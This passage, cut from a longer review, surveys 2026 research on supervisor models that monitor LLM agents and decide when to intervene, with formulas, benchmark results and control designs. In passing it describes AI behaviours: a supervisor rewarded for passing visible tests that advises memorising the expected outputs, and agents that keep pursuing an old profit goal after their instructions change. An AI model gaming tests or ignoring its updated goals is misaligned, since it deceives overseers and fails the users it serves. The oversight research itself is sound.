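| Plan at the start | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| Check at the end | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| Notes along the way | +1.84 | +6.66 |

The trained supervisor wrote an average of 0.93 notes per question, and the agent took slightly fewer turns than it did alone. Lowering the threshold so that the supervisor intervened as often as possible raised the gain to 17.11 points. At that rate, the supervisor is close to directing every move, and writing six notes would add about three minutes to each question.

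Some of the gain may be unrelated to drift, because the supervisor is a newer model than the agent and its notes can supply better searches. Planning and checking had the same advantage but helped less, so the timing of the advice evidently matters. But Shen and colleagues don't report how often the agent drifted or how well the supervisor would have answered the questions by itself.

The same supervisor also helped agents it had not trained with, raising the scores of three other small models by 5.9 to 15.8 points. On three harder web-search benchmarks, average accuracy rose by about 10 points on one and 7 on another, and stayed the same on the third.

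In a second experiment, the supervisor watched a team of a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summariser. Whenever one of them handed over its work, the supervisor could let it through, attach a note or send it back. An untrained supervisor that had to intervene at every handover lowered the average score by 7.14 points and raised the number of turns per question from 9.2 to 24.1. The supervisor may have added to the needless rejections it was supposed to stop. Even when it intervened less often, the score fell by 1.04 points.

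After training, the supervisor that reviewed every handover raised the score by 5.34 points, and the team took 11.9 turns. Almost all of the gain came from questions that require several pieces of evidence. On two of the three benchmarks with simpler questions, the team did worse than without supervision.

### When stepping in does harm

A supervisor can spoil a run that would have succeeded, so predicting failure accurately isn't enough. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off as

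change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the agent's failure rate without help, r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it spoils. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, p was about 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The formula gives 0.107 − 0.062, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only 40% of the time, the same r and d would have meant a loss of about 29 points. Intervention breaks even when p equals d/(r + d), which here is 82%.

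Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. It rated an example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, these interventions cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to about 38%, while another model's rate barely fell. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer.

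Two runs can also be equally likely to fail even if intervening could save only one of them. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs to the same point and tried each of three options from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Handing over was best in 46% of the states with a high predicted risk of failure, and quitting was best in 48%.

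One supervisor was then trained to predict failure, and another to predict what intervening would achieve. On 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert, the second supervisor handed over to it less often than the first (35% of runs compared with 48%) and succeeded more often (45% compared with 37%).

Missed errors can do more harm than false alarms. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a supervisor called HiSentinel to review each action of a coding agent before it takes effect. Two variants that raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors solved 34% and 36% of the test tasks, compared with 44% for the full version and 30% for the agent alone. They explain that the agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, while a missed error goes straight into the code. HiSentinel also gives specific advice, which may be easier for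 the agent to judge than a general warning. But Vasudev and colleagues found that more detailed feedback made MiniMax-M2.1 do even worse, so which kind of mistake does more harm depends partly on the agent.

### Whether, where and how to steer

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the harm directly. They took 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks and restarted each run from every step except the last, using four kinds of help:

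- The agent reflects on its progress towards the goal.
- A critic checks the work and suggests a correction.
- A stronger model chooses the next action.
- An adviser gives guidance based on a list of the agent's past failures.

This produced about 82,000 continuations. For each one, they recorded the new score minus the original score. A successful run already has the full score, so intervening can only lower it or leave it unchanged. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, intervening at a random step lowered the scores of successful runs by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

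An agent's own uncertainty gave some indication of which runs would fail, but it was a poor guide to where to intervene. One measure, the agent's estimate of whether its own step was correct, was among the worst at detecting failing runs but the most consistent at finding steps where help worked. The step with the first visible error was also often the wrong place to intervene. In runs that could be saved, that error usually came in the last third, while help worked best in the middle.

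Li and colleagues' supervisor, VoS (Value of Steering), therefore learns from the measured changes in score. At each step, it estimates how much intervening would change the result, and it intervenes if the estimate is high enough. Unlike Shen and colleagues' priority, this value is negative where intervening does harm. A *harm budget* sets the threshold for intervening. With 200 successful training runs and a budget of 10%, for example, the threshold is the level that only 20 of them reach. The budget may not hold exactly on new tasks.

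VoS outperformed the unaided agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode of use, by an average of 7.8 points. On AppWorld, intervening once in every run lowered the Qwen agent's score by 9.9 points, while VoS raised it by about 1 point.

Part of the improvement came from restarting the agent, which can change the result even without any help. When Li and colleagues subtracted this effect, VoS's largest gain fell from 25.9 points to 17.3, and one of its smallest disappeared. In half of the combinations, VoS also waits until the run is over and then goes back to an earlier step. That works in a simulation, but a real agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

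Limiting how long a supervisor stays in control may also help. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that tells an agent whether to ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. Its training data showed the effect of a single intervention, after which the agent continued alone. The controller therefore returns control to the agent permanently once it has made the same choice three times in a row. The researchers compared five rules for limiting intervention, and only this one still had a positive effect after they adjusted for the mix of tasks.

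### Decisions left to a person

Shen and colleagues trained their supervisor on questions with known answers and rewarded it for helping the agent match them. The supervisor can bring an agent back to the goal as written, but its training gives it no way to learn that the goal was badly stated or that the user has changed their mind. Suppose the shopper who asked for two blue shirts now wants red ones but hasn't said so. If the agent looked at red shirts, the supervisor would probably send it back to the blue ones.

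A wrong reward would cause a similar problem. If a coding agent's supervisor earned its reward whenever the visible tests passed, training would encourage it to write notes advising the agent to memorise the expected outputs.

Telling the system about a new goal may not be enough either. Menon and colleagues switched the instructions from profit to low emissions halfway through a run, without announcing the change in a message. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A supervisor that reads the same history might make the same mistake. Shen and colleagues did not test a supervisor on a goal that changed during a task.

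Some supervisors can ask a person for input. HiSentinel can let an action through, send the agent back to reconsider, or pause and ask for missing information, permission or a preference. It learned when to pause partly from real sessions in which coding agents had asked their users questions. On tasks with important details removed, it raised the share solved from 23% to 33% with one agent, and from 58% to 61% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it can ask only about gaps it recognises, and there is no obvious gap when an instruction is clear but no longer reflects what the user wants.

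Somebody also has to decide how much different mistakes matter. VoS chooses its harm budget to get the highest task score, which treats a spoiled success and a rescued failure of the same size as equally important. Someone whose agent handles payments may disagree. Liu and colleagues' controller makes the choice explicit by ranking each option by

Q = P(success) − λ × cost − η × P(critical error)

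where the cost covers steps such as questions to the user, and a critical error is an irreversible action without the required permission. The weights λ and η (eta) set how much each of these counts. Suppose an agent could place an order now or ask first, with an 80% chance of success either way. Ordering now costs nothing but carries a 5% risk of a critical error. Asking removes that risk and has a cost of 0.4, and λ is 0.1, so asking is worth 0.76. If η is 0.5, ordering now is worth 0.775 and the agent goes ahead. If η is 2, ordering now is worth 0.70 and the agent asks.
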